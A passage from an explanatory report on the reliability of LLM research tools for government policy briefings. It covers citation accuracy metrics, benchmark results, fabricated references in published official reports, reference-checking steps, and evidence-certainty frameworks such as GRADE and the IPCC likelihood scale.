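| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.838 |

By the usual standard of p < 0.05, participants trusted the LLM less with PaperTrail and found the interface harder to use, but there was no significant change in how much of the draft they kept. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the interface had no effect. More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time, and one said they had "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question.

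The trust result is fairly persuasive, but the reliance result is harder to interpret. With 26 people, the study could easily have missed a modest change in editing. PaperTrail annotated the chatbot's answers but not the draft, so participants had to work out which sentences of the draft their doubts applied to. Nobody graded the final texts, and a participant who corrected one badly wrong number would have scored almost the same as one who changed nothing. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they rushed through without using the tool's features, and those people may well have relied on the draft the most.

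A ministry therefore shouldn't assume that showing analysts more provenance will lead them to correct more errors. Putting the flags in the draft the analyst is editing and allowing time to follow them up would remove two of the obstacles in this study.

### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall and precision turn the results of these checks into two numbers:

Citation recall = claims that their cited sources fully support / all claims

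Citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

In the invented briefing, an expert finds that the cited sources fully support 34 of the 40 claims, so recall is 85%. The expert also finds that 44 of the 50 citations support the claim they are attached to, so precision is 88%. The six failed citations need not be attached to the six claims that lack full support. For example, a claim about cost with no citation lowers recall but doesn't affect precision.

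Tests define recall and precision differently. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that requires full support for recall but counts partial support towards precision. It also calculates precision for each claim, then averages across claims. Suppose that 30 claims in the invented briefing have one citation and 10 have two. If the six bad citations are each one of two on different claims, six claims score 50% and 34 score 100%, so the average is 92.5%. If each bad citation is the only one for its claim, the average is 85%. In both cases, 44 of the 50 citations are good, so calculating precision over all citations together would give 88%.

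Neither measure weights claims by importance, and one of the six unsupported claims could be the briefing's main finding. Neither detects omissions, so a briefing that cited only the successful trials, and cited them accurately, would score 100% on both.

### How well current tools do

Much of the recent testing concerns "deep research" tools, which run many searches on their own and write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 LLMs write such reports from the open web, then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. GPT-5.4 scored 100%, 94% and 48% on these three checks. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scores for factual support ranged from 39% to 77%. Readers therefore can't assume that a cited page supports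 a claim just because it is on the right topic.

More searching made the models' citations less reliable. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, such as searches, the cited pages supported 79% of its claims. With up to 150 calls, that share fell to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models confuse facts from different sources as they gather more material. Longer searches may also lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support.

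The trend is more convincing than the exact percentages. The software treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, though it may not have applied to all of them. The LLM that judged whether pages supported claims had to mark uncertain cases as failures. Both choices probably lowered the scores.

Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall in the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a widely used set of research tasks. Nvidia's AI-Q scored 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller LLM than the other two use for their final reports, and it often attached an invented statistic to a real source. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original documents.

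Other results look much better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites 2025 figures from the developers of DeepResearch Bench, in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites DRACO, a 2026 test based on requests from Perplexity users. The best system on that test scored 65% for citation quality.

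These figures differ partly because the tests measured different things. The 2025 test measured whether a cited page supported its claim, which is close to precision, so it ignored claims with no citation. Precision and recall can differ widely even for one tool. On a set of 50 questions, AI-Q had a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 64.5%. A vendor could therefore advertise "88% citation accuracy" for a tool whose reports leave more than a third of their claims without full support.

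### Where the errors enter

Deep research tools usually divide work among several LLM agents. Some search and summarise, others combine the summaries into notes, and a main agent writes the report. Hirsch and colleagues checked each agent's output against the material it had received. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts from single documents had errors, compared with 70.8% of the sentences in the notes that combined several documents. The main agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 30% of its errors were statements that its material didn't support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations.

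They then tried two simple fixes. One gave the main agent the original extracts instead of the notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised recall by about five percentage points, to just under 70%, and precision rose to 94.1% with the extracts and 91.0% with the instruction. The standard errors on recall were three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But passing on the original wording is easy and gives the analyst a passage to check.

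### How far to trust an automatic judge

Most of these measurements rely on an LLM to judge whether a source supports a claim, and the choice of LLM can change the result. Goo and colleagues ran five automatic checkers on the same answers from scientific literature tools. Depending on the checker, the share of citations rated as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The checkers mostly agreed about which citations were good but often flagged different ones as bad.

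They also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled. The last two columns of the table apply those results to the invented briefing, which has 44 good citations and six bad ones.

| Checker | Supported pairs accepted | Unsupported pairs rejected | Good citations flagged (of 44) | Bad citations flagged (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% | 4 | 3 |
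| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 24 | 6 |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | 31 | 6 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% | 33 | 6 |

A lenient checker would miss half of the bad citations, and a strict one would make the analyst reread most of the good ones. The labelled pairs were probably harder than typical tool output, since even the strictest checker flagged only about 18% of the citations in real answers. Checkers seem to differ mainly in how strict they are. When Goo and colleagues adjusted three checkers to catch the same share of bad citations, all three performed about equally well.

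A team can therefore choose the line itself. Goo and colleagues take a set of citations that people have labelled as unsupported, and sort them by the checker's support score, from lowest to highest. If there are n of them and the team is willing to miss a share α of bad citations, it uses the score at position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

and flags every new citation with that score or lower. With 99 labelled citations and a tolerance of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th score becomes the threshold. A new unsupported citation then has at least a 90% chance of getting a flag. This holds only if the new bad citations resemble the labelled ones, so a ministry would need examples from its own field. The method also doesn't limit how many good citations get flagged.

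Studies often report how well a judge agrees with people as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The LLM judge that Hirsch and colleagues used gave the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences. Its kappa was 0.62, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of the sentences. Two people labelling the same sentences reached a kappa of 0.71, so part of the difficulty lies in the task itself. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports higher kappas, from 0.79 to 0.88 for five kinds of judgement about citations, and *LegalCiteTrust* reports 0.82. An LLM judge can therefore work well when the categories suit it, but may not do as well on a different task.

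Agreement about whole reports can be much lower. When Hwang and colleagues asked experts to rank reports from different tools by overall quality, the experts agreed with one another 55% of the time and with the LLM judge's scores about 52% of the time. The researchers conclude that such rankings are useful for comparing tools overall, but not for testing how well a judge measures one thing, such as citation support.

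To check an automatic judge, people need to label a sample themselves. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes people doing this either from scratch or after seeing the LLM's label. Seeing the label first may be quicker, but it may also sway people, so labels made from scratch are a fairer test. For a single briefing, the team could skip the automatic judge and check the claims by hand. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators took about 10 minutes per sentence, so checking 40 claims at that pace would take almost seven hours.

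### What to store, and why the answer may still change

If someone asks six months later where the 40% figure in the invented briefing came from, the ministry can answer only if the tool recorded the source at the time.

| What to store | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact model version and its settings | A provider can change the model behind a product name |
| The full prompt, including the developer's hidden instructions | Small changes in wording can change the answer |
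| The search queries, and the version of the collection | A later search may return different studies |
| The retrieved passages, as the LLM received them | Web pages change, move or disappear |
| The notes and drafts from intermediate steps | They show where an error entered |
| The date and time | A reader can tell which studies were too new to include |

Martin-Boyle and colleagues report their exact model version, settings and prompts. They also extracted the claims from their papers in advance, so others can audit the claims separately from the answers.

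Saved passages are most useful for checking the answer. Hirsch and colleagues judged citations against the documents in each system's log rather than downloading the pages again, because paywalls and changing content could have given them a different text. The log also listed the addresses the system had really visited, so they could discard any that the LLM had made up.

Even with all of this, the same question may produce different answers when asked again. The software usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but tiny rounding differences between computers can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks. In a tool that runs many searches, one different word in an early query can bring up different studies, which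 may change the later steps too.

Switching models can make a larger difference. In *From Overload to Insights*, Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues (2026) used two LLMs to extract requirements for an AI assistant from 224 documents. One produced 3,062 candidate requirements and the other 2,303. The researchers required a source quotation for each one, then checked and reworked the combined results by hand.

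Running the question again can still be useful. If the 40% figure appears in only two of five runs of the invented query, the analyst should look at it closely. Even if it appears in all five, the tool may have misread the same passage each time, so the analyst still has to compare the claim with the stored passage.

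## How false references reached official documents, and how to catch them

Several governments and a large consultancy have published references to works that don't exist, even though a source's existence is the easiest thing to check about a citation. Outsiders often found the errors with simple checks, such as clicking on links or asking the listed authors.

### Cases from May 2025 to August 2026

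In May 2025 the US Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission published a report on chronic disease in children. It had 522 footnotes, according to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*. Undark's *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (2025) reports that the news outlet NOTUS found seven cited sources that appear not to exist. One was a paper on anxiety in adolescents, supposedly by the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who does study mental health but said she hadn't written it.

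The MAHA report also misused real research. In Fortune's *RFK Jr.’s ‘MAHA report’ revealed to have cited studies that don’t exist* (2025), the lung specialist Harold Farber objects that the report used 2011–2015 data from one public insurance programme in Texas as evidence about national care in 2025. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and released a revised version within hours, according to iAfrica's overview of such cases.

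The same overview covers two reports by the consultancy Deloitte. In August 2025 the *Australian Financial Review* raised concerns about one written for Australia's employment department, in which academics said they had found fake references and fabricated quotations. Deloitte issued a corrected version and later gave the government a partial refund. In November *The Independent* reported fake citations in the other, a 526-page report on health care for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte corrected and reissued that one too.

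The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published two reports with false sources in October and November 2025. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, grew suspicious because many passages seemed inconclusive, then found that links to the sources didn't work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. George (2026) notes in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* that ENISA later published a revised version that corrected some of the links.

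South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy that contained false references. The communications department published the draft, with 67 references, on 10 April 2026. On 24 April, an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems in the draft, according to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*. News24, a news site, reported fictitious references the next day. At least six of the 67 were false. Malatsi announced the withdrawal on 26 April, and the formal notice followed on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

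The department now hopes to take a new draft to Cabinet by March 2027. The World Bank has left South Africa off its map of economies with a national AI strategy, citing the withdrawal. In iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026), Malatsi says his office examined the substance of the policy from the first draft onwards but trusted the references without checking them.

Within a week the country had a second case, a white paper on immigration that Cabinet had recently approved. Bettencourt (2026) reports in *South Africa* that News24 found 102 of its 148 references to be fake. The Department of Home Affairs suspended two senior officials, withdrew the reference list and appointed a law firm to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022. In *Home Affairs suspends two officials over AI use*, the department says that the text never cites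 the listed references and that someone seems to have attached the list afterwards. It therefore stands by the policy itself. That may be reasonable, but a list with no links to the text couldn't have shown readers what the policy was based on, even if every entry had been real.

The most recent case went to court. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told organisations seeking grants to prevent teenage pregnancy that they had to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Its notices gave seven citations in support. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes what a lawyer for the plaintiffs found when she checked them:

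- Two of the articles appeared to be made up.
- Three named real authors but the wrong journals. These authors had published articles with similar titles elsewhere, which did not support HHS's claims. One was about sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners, whereas HHS had cited it on the decisions of adolescents.
- She did not challenge the other two.

On 19 August the federal judge, Christopher Cooper (2026), granted part of the plaintiffs' request in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* and barred HHS from carrying out the policy until a final ruling. The New Republic's *Judge Tells RFK Jr. to Stop Using Fake AI Studies* quotes a passage in which Cooper found that, besides the citation problems, HHS had offered no evidence for allowing only abstinence strategies. The case continues, and the docket kept by Georgetown Law (2026) lists new filings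 in mid-September.

### What is known about the use of AI

A false reference doesn't prove that anyone used AI. People also mistype titles, copy mistakes from other documents and sometimes invent sources. The evidence of AI use is much stronger in some of these cases than in others.

| Document | Evidence of AI use | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report for Australia | Deloitte confirmed in writing that generative AI had caused errors in citations | Where the alleged false quotations came from |
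| Deloitte's report for Newfoundland and Labrador | iAfrica attributes the fake citations to generative AI | How Deloitte's staff used it |
| ENISA's reports | ENISA admitted to AI-generated false sources, according to iAfrica | How many of the 26 wrong footnotes came from AI |
| South Africa's AI policy | Two suspended officials acknowledged using ChatGPT for editing | Whether ChatGPT produced the false references |
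| South Africa's immigration white paper | The department speaks of "apparent" AI hallucinations | Who or what produced the list |
| The MAHA report | Some links carried a tag typical of ChatGPT | Whether ChatGPT produced the seven missing sources |
| HHS's grant notices | The pattern of errors | Whether anyone used AI at all |

In the HHS case, Cooper called the errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". This is a plausible inference from how the citations look, but it is weaker evidence than Deloitte's admission.

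The tag in the MAHA report is more direct evidence. *The Washington Post* found it in dozens of footnotes, according to George. It suggests that someone copied links from ChatGPT, though such links can lead to real pages. KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected* reports that the White House did not confirm that anyone had used AI.

In South Africa, Malatsi first called unverified AI citations "the most plausible explanation" for the false references in the draft policy, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). A month later, his department's director-general told Parliament that the references came from a Chilean document, which officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the false references in the policy had been copied from that document,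 the director-general would not confirm it. If they were, the drafters repeated someone else's errors, and using ChatGPT for editing may not have caused them.

An editor can catch false references before publication by checking them, without having to determine where they came from. Software meant to detect AI-written text is less useful here. George describes such detectors as improving but imperfect, and warns that false alarms can damage people's reputations.

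### Why an LLM invents references

An LLM generates references the same way it generates the rest of its text, by predicting probable tokens. It usually gets the details of a famous paper right because they appear so often in its training text. An obscure paper may appear there once or not at all, but the LLM still produces a plausible reference, and nothing in this process checks whether the paper exists.

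In the invented case, an LLM working without a search might produce a title about vegetated filter strips and nitrate, credit it to a real soil scientist and name a real journal. The reference would look right to a hydrologist because every part would be typical of the field. The false references in the MAHA report and the HHS notices also credited real researchers with papers they hadn't written.

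The risk is probably greatest when someone writes the text first and then asks an LLM for sources to support it. The model can supply references whether or not any evidence exists. Crosscheck points out that HHS's citations appeared just where the department needed evidence and had little. The law reserves 75% of the programme's money for replicating approaches that rigorous evaluation has shown to work, but HHS admitted in its notice that there was a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy.

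With retrieval, the typical error is a real work misdescribed or cited for a claim it doesn't support, rather than an invented reference. A RAG tool can copy the authors, title and year from a database record instead of generating them. George calls grounding in retrieved, linkable sources the design choice most associated with lower fabrication. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, GPT-5.4's links all worked, but the linked sources often didn't support its claims.

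Fabricated references can still get into a RAG tool's output. The LLM may add one from its training to those the search found, or repeat one from a document it retrieved, as South Africa's human drafters may have done with the Chilean document.

### Measured fabrication rates

George cites two studies that counted fabricated references. In the first, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2023, researchers had ChatGPT write literature reviews. ChatGPT fabricated 55% of its citations when running GPT-3.5 and 18% when running GPT-4. Among the citations to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors. Therefore, only about 26% of all GPT-3.5's citations (0.45 × 0.57) and 62% of GPT-4's (0.82 × 0.76) were real and free of such errors.

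The second study appeared in *JMIR Mental Health* in 2025 and tested GPT-4o. About one in five of the model's citations were fabricated, and nearly two-thirds were either fabricated or inaccurate. GPT-4o's worse result doesn't show that it was less reliable than the older GPT-4, because the studies covered different subjects and may have counted different things as errors.

Fabrication rates for the same model also vary widely. When GPT-4o answered Asai and colleagues' specialised questions without a search, its rate was 78% to 90%. The *JMIR* study found more fabrication on specialised or less prominent topics than on well-known ones, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither 20% nor 90% is a safe estimate for a current model. The difference between topics will probably last longer than these rates, because it depends on how often the training text mentions a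 paper. Fabrication is therefore most likely on subjects where few readers would notice it.

Adding a web search to ChatGPT led two researchers to reverse their advice about using it. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how Haman and Školník tested ChatGPT in 2023 as a tool for literature reviews. Two-thirds of the papers it listed did not exist, and the researchers firmly recommended against using it in research. Two years later they repeated the experiment with Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web before it writes. It was very effective at identifying real and influential papers, so they wrote that they "must now take the opposite stance" and strongly recommended it.

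Their reversal is convincing on whether the papers exist, since the tool now looks them up. It is weaker support for using the tool to summarise evidence, because the tool can list real, influential papers but still describe their findings wrongly and leave out little-known trials.

### How to check a reference

The check has four steps, and a reference has to pass all of them.

1. *Resolve the identifier.* Most recent journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page. For a work without one, the analyst opens the web address or searches for the exact title in a library catalogue. A dead link is a reason to look further, not proof of fabrication, because organisations rearrange their websites.
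2. *Match the title, authors, journal and year.* An LLM can generate a DOI that belongs to a different paper, so a working code isn't enough. Three of HHS's citations would have failed this step, since the named journals never published the articles. A difference of one year may be harmless, for instance if the tool cited a preprint of a paper that a journal published later.
3. *Open the source.* A catalogue entry shows that a work exists but not what it found. The analyst has to see the text itself before judging whether it supports the claim.
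4. *Confirm the quotation.* The analyst searches the source for the exact words, and for any figures the document takes from it. The reference behind a fabricated quotation may be perfectly real, so the first two steps won't catch it.

If the first two steps find nothing, the analyst can check the contents page of the journal issue that supposedly contains the article. The listed author can also confirm whether the article is real, as Keyes did for NOTUS.

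Software can do most of the first two steps by comparing each reference with a database of publications. The software has to query a real database, because an LLM answering from memory may confirm a false reference for the same reason it would generate one. George notes that academic publishers already screen references at scale through shared systems, and suggests that governments require similar audits of the research they commission, much as they require financial audits before publishing budgets. Reports from agencies and charities are often missing from publication databases, so a person will have to check many of them.

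When a reference fails a check, it is better to treat the claim it supported as having no source, search for evidence again, and change or delete the claim if the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose the reference behind the 40% reduction in the invented briefing turns out to be fabricated. If the analyst only replaced it with a real paper on planted strips, the briefing would look sound again, but nobody would know where the 40% came from. The MAHA report's revised version came out within hours, which left little time to search for new evidence and correct the claims.

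The check will also pass fraudulent papers, because they do exist. According to George, journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, largely because of businesses that sell fake manuscripts. Finding fraudulent papers also requires a search for retractions.

### Why a sample is not enough

An editor short of time might check ten references at random and assume that the rest are similar. Suppose that two of the 50 citations in the invented briefing are fabricated. Ten checks leave 40 citations unchecked, and the editor misses both false ones if both are among those 40. The chance that the first is among them is 40/50. If it is, 39 unchecked places remain for the second, out of 49. The chance of missing both is therefore

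40/50 × 39/49 = 64%

For South Africa's AI policy, ten checks would have left 57 of the 67 references unchecked, and all six false ones would have had to be among them:

57/67 × 56/66 × 55/65 × 54/64 × 53/63 × 52/62 = 36%

The table applies the same calculation to the other documents with published counts. The last column shows how many random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one bad reference.

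| Document | References | Known to be false or wrong | Chance that ten checks miss them all | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration white paper | 148 | 102 | less than 0.001% | 3 |
| South Africa's AI policy | 67 | 6 | 36% | 26 |
| ENISA report | 492 | 26 | 58% | 53 |
| MAHA report | 522 | 7 | 87% | 181 |

The counts may be too low because they include only the false references that someone has found. If South Africa's policy contained more than six, a person checking ten of its references would have been more likely to find a false one.

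Checking a small sample works well when most of the references are false. Two random checks of the immigration white paper would have had about a 90% chance of finding a false reference, so it is unlikely that anyone had done even that. A small sample can easily miss a few false references among many real ones, which is the more likely situation once a tool can search for sources. Finding one false reference also doesn't locate the others. Even 26 random checks of South Africa's AI policy would have found only two or three of its six false references, on average.

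It therefore makes sense to check that every reference exists. Assuming the first two steps take two minutes per reference, 67 references take a little over two hours and 492 take about 16. If software tries to match the references first, the analyst only has to check those it fails to match. Reading each source closely enough to judge whether it supports the claim takes much longer, so if time runs short, it is better to sample at this stage, after checking the claims that matter most to the decision.

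## Saying how strong the evidence is

Even if every reference in the invented briefing is real and supports its claim, the minister still needs to know how far to rely on the evidence. The studies may be too few, too small or too poorly designed to show whether planted strips reduce nitrate. This certainty of evidence is separate from the chance that the tool misreported the studies, so a label such as "90% confident" is of little use unless the tool shows which of the two the number describes.

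### GRADE

Medical reviewers often use a framework called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations) to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate a body of studies rather than a single study, and they rate each outcome separately. In the invented case, the evidence that strips reduce nitrate could be rated moderate while the evidence about their cost is rated very low.

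Reviewers set the starting level by the type of study. The evidence in *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, which covers treatment for swallowing problems after a stroke, started at high because most of it came from randomised trials. The evidence in *Mitral Valve Prolapse and Anxiety Disorders* started at low because most of the studies were observational, meaning that researchers compared groups without assigning anyone to them. Reviewers then look for problems in five domains.

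| Domain | What reviewers ask | A problem in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could the way the studies were run have distorted the results? | Researchers put the strips on the better-managed fields |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree? | Some trials found a 70% reduction and others almost none |
| Indirectness | Do the studies match the question? | The trial fields had no drainage pipes, but the ministry's farms do |
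| Imprecision | Is there too little data to pin down the effect? | The average reduction could plausibly be anything from 5% to 70% |
| Publication bias | Are studies with unwelcome results missing? | Journals published the successes, and the failures stayed in agency files |

Each problem lowers the rating by one or two levels, depending on how serious it is. If the invented trials were randomised, their evidence would start at high and drop to low, losing one level for inconsistency and one for indirectness. Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance if the effect is very large or if wider strips consistently remove more nitrate.

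Some of these judgements depend on what the decision-maker needs. Suppose the invented trials give an average reduction of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 60%. If the minister wants to know whether strips reduce nitrate at all, imprecision isn't a concern, because the whole interval is above zero. If the water is only safe after a reduction of at least 25%, reviewers would lower the rating, because the interval includes reductions on both sides of that threshold. According to *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026), the threshold is one of many things a person has to specify before software can help with a rating. Gordon Guyatt helped to develop GRADE and is now working on an AI tool for it.

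Once a person has set the threshold, fixed rules can help rate the evidence. Reviewers have trouble separating inconsistency from imprecision, because both can make an estimate vague. *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision* proposes comparing two ways of averaging the trials. A fixed-effect average assumes that strips work equally well everywhere. A random-effects average allows the effect to vary from place to place, so its interval widens when trials disagree. If only the random-effects interval crosses the ministry's 25% threshold, the main problem is probably disagreement between trials. If both intervals cross it, there is probably too little data. The GRADE Working Group is developing a module called GRADErater that could apply such rules without relying on an LLM's judgement.

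### The IPCC's confidence and likelihood terms

IPCC authors use two scales. *Confidence* has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on the quality of the evidence and on how far the studies agree. *Likelihood* expresses a probability, so authors need some way to quantify it, such as statistics or model runs. The panel's 2010 guidance note for authors sets these ranges:

| Term | Probability |
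|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | more than 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so something that is 97% probable is also "likely" in the IPCC's sense. Confidence can be high even when likelihood is low. If many good studies agree that an event's probability is below 10%, authors can have high confidence that it is very unlikely.

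A tool that summarises IPCC reports can easily lose their likelihood and confidence ratings. It might shorten "strips are likely to reduce nitrate (medium confidence)" to "strips reduce nitrate", or use "likely" in its everyday sense, which a reader would take for an IPCC rating. "High" certainty in GRADE and "high confidence" in an IPCC report come from different procedures, so a briefing that draws on both should copy each rating word for word and name the scale.

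### How Policy Atlas scores evidence

Policy documents rarely come with a rating of their evidence, so Nesta has tried to have Policy Atlas produce one. Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints* describes an early five-star version, in which one star meant anecdotal evidence and five meant a robust randomised trial with a large sample. A separate score for predicted impact ran from "speculative claims" to "strong causal evidence". But those labels also describe the quality of the evidence, so an intervention with a tiny but well-proven effect could presumably have scored five for impact.

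Nesta dropped the single rating for evidence because the LLM struggled with different types of document and scored them inconsistently. The score also compressed too much. A three could have meant a large observational study or a very small trial, and a user who disagreed had nothing specific to challenge. The current version of Policy Atlas separates what the LLM judges from what fixed rules decide:

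1. *Screening.* An LLM checks whether each document is relevant.
2. *Classification.* An LLM, GPT-5.2, reads the title and abstract and assigns the document to a category of evidence, with an explanation and a confidence score. The tool uses the classification only if this score is above a threshold.
3. *Base score.* Each category has a fixed score. Systematic reviews and meta-analyses (which combine the results of several studies statistically) are at the top and expert opinion is at the bottom.
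4. *Penalties.* Simple rules then lower the score of some studies of cause and effect, for example those with small samples.
5. *Theme score.* The tool groups documents about similar interventions into themes. Each theme gets the highest qualifying category score among its documents, but the tool caps it if the samples are small, if there is only one study or if there is little evidence overall.

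Nesta hasn't published the score values in its account, so the values in this example are invented. Suppose a trial scores 4, expert opinion scores 1, and a study with a small sample loses one point. The theme "planted strips" contains one small field trial and 11 opinion pieces. The trial scores 4 − 1 = 3, the highest score in the theme, but a cap of 2 for themes with only one study lowers the theme's score to 2. Because the tool takes the highest score, adding weak documents doesn't lower the theme's score. If the tool averaged the scores, the theme would get (3 + 11) / 12, or about 1.2, and each new opinion piece would make the trial count for less.

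Nesta describes no rule that lowers a score, as GRADE would, when studies disagree or took place in conditions unlike the user's. If five large trials found that strips worked and five found that they did not, the theme would still get the full score for trials. The category is also a poor guide to how well the researchers did their work. A careless systematic review gets the same base score as a careful one, and its title and abstract may not reveal the difference. A minister can therefore use the scores to see what kind of evidence exists, but they are not certainty ratings in the GRADE sense.

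Nesta tested the classification on 90 human-labelled samples from its three areas of work. It tried several combinations of prompts and models and chose GPT-5.2 because it was the most accurate, but doesn't report its accuracy. With 90 samples, even a score of 90% would have a margin of error from about 82% to 95%. Choosing the best of several combinations on the same samples also tends to make the chosen one look slightly better than it is. The test covers only the categories, not whether experts would agree with the resulting scores. Nesta has said that it needs to compare the tool's conclusions with policy blueprints written by experts.

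### Whether one hierarchy suits every field

The hierarchy draws on medicine and on the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, which ranks evaluations by how well they can show cause and effect. But policymakers also ask other kinds of questions. In the invented case, the ministry would learn more about why farmers plough up their strips after two years from 20 good interviews than from a randomised trial of nitrate levels. A hierarchy built for causal questions would put those interviews near the bottom.

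Nesta accepts that its hierarchy reflects "a particular evidence-based worldview", but says that Policy Atlas keeps lower-ranked evidence and shows how it classified each document, so that users can apply their own judgement. The scheme gives randomised trials the same score as quasi-experimental studies, which compare groups without assigning them at random, although many researchers would rank trials higher. Nesta thinks finer distinctions would make the scheme harder to understand.

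This answers the objection only in part. A user who opens the list of documents can see the interviews and decide that they matter. But the categories also affect which evidence the tool prioritises in its executive summary, and a busy user may read only that. Nesta leaves open whether different fields should have different hierarchies. It suggests, for example, that in adult social care a small study of people's experience of a service may not deserve a penalty for its size, whereas in education a small sample may deserve a larger penalty. One possible solution is to let the type of question determine the ranking, since the same ministry may ask both whether strips work and why farmers remove them.

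Scoring a document also differs from rating everything known about a question. The OECD distinguishes standards for judging the studies behind a single intervention from standards for judging a whole body of evidence. Policy Atlas turns document scores into an overall rating by taking the maximum and applying caps, whereas GRADE reviewers consider how the studies fit together.

### Whether an LLM can assign a rating

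According to the IPCC workshop briefing, AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings. One reason it gives is that experts draw on unpublished knowledge and their understanding of physical mechanisms. The briefing also cites research in which general-purpose LLMs tended to be overconfident and specialised models struggled to capture the reasoning behind the IPCC's ratings. It treats this inability as inherent in how the systems work and says gradual improvement won't remove it.

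*ClimateX* (2023) tests how accurately LLMs can assess the confidence levels that the panel gave to sentences in its latest IPCC reports. An LLM may have been trained on those reports, though, and could recall the ratings instead of assessing them. Letting the LLM reason for longer may not help. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which also draws on IPCC material, links longer reasoning to worse calibration.

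Tools that predict GRADE judgements do much better in some domains than in others. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of attempts to automate medical guidelines, describes two such tools. EvidenceGRADEr had an F1 score of 0.78 for risk of bias but only 0.31 for inconsistency (disagreement between studies). (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.) The other tool was right 97% of the time on imprecision, 90% on inconsistency and 73% on risk of bias. A single accuracy figure for "GRADE ratings" could mislead a buyer by hiding these differences. The results don't show which tool is better, because the two were scored on different measures.

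Newer LLMs are much better than older ones at some of the judgements that go into a rating. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* compared LLMs' ratings of the risk of bias in trials with human ratings. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. For the overall judgement, GPT-5 reached 0.78, compared with 0.42 to 0.44 for two older models. But agreement was uneven across the five parts of the assessment. It was about 0.64 to 0.71 for three of them and only about 0.3 for the part on how a trial measured its outcomes.

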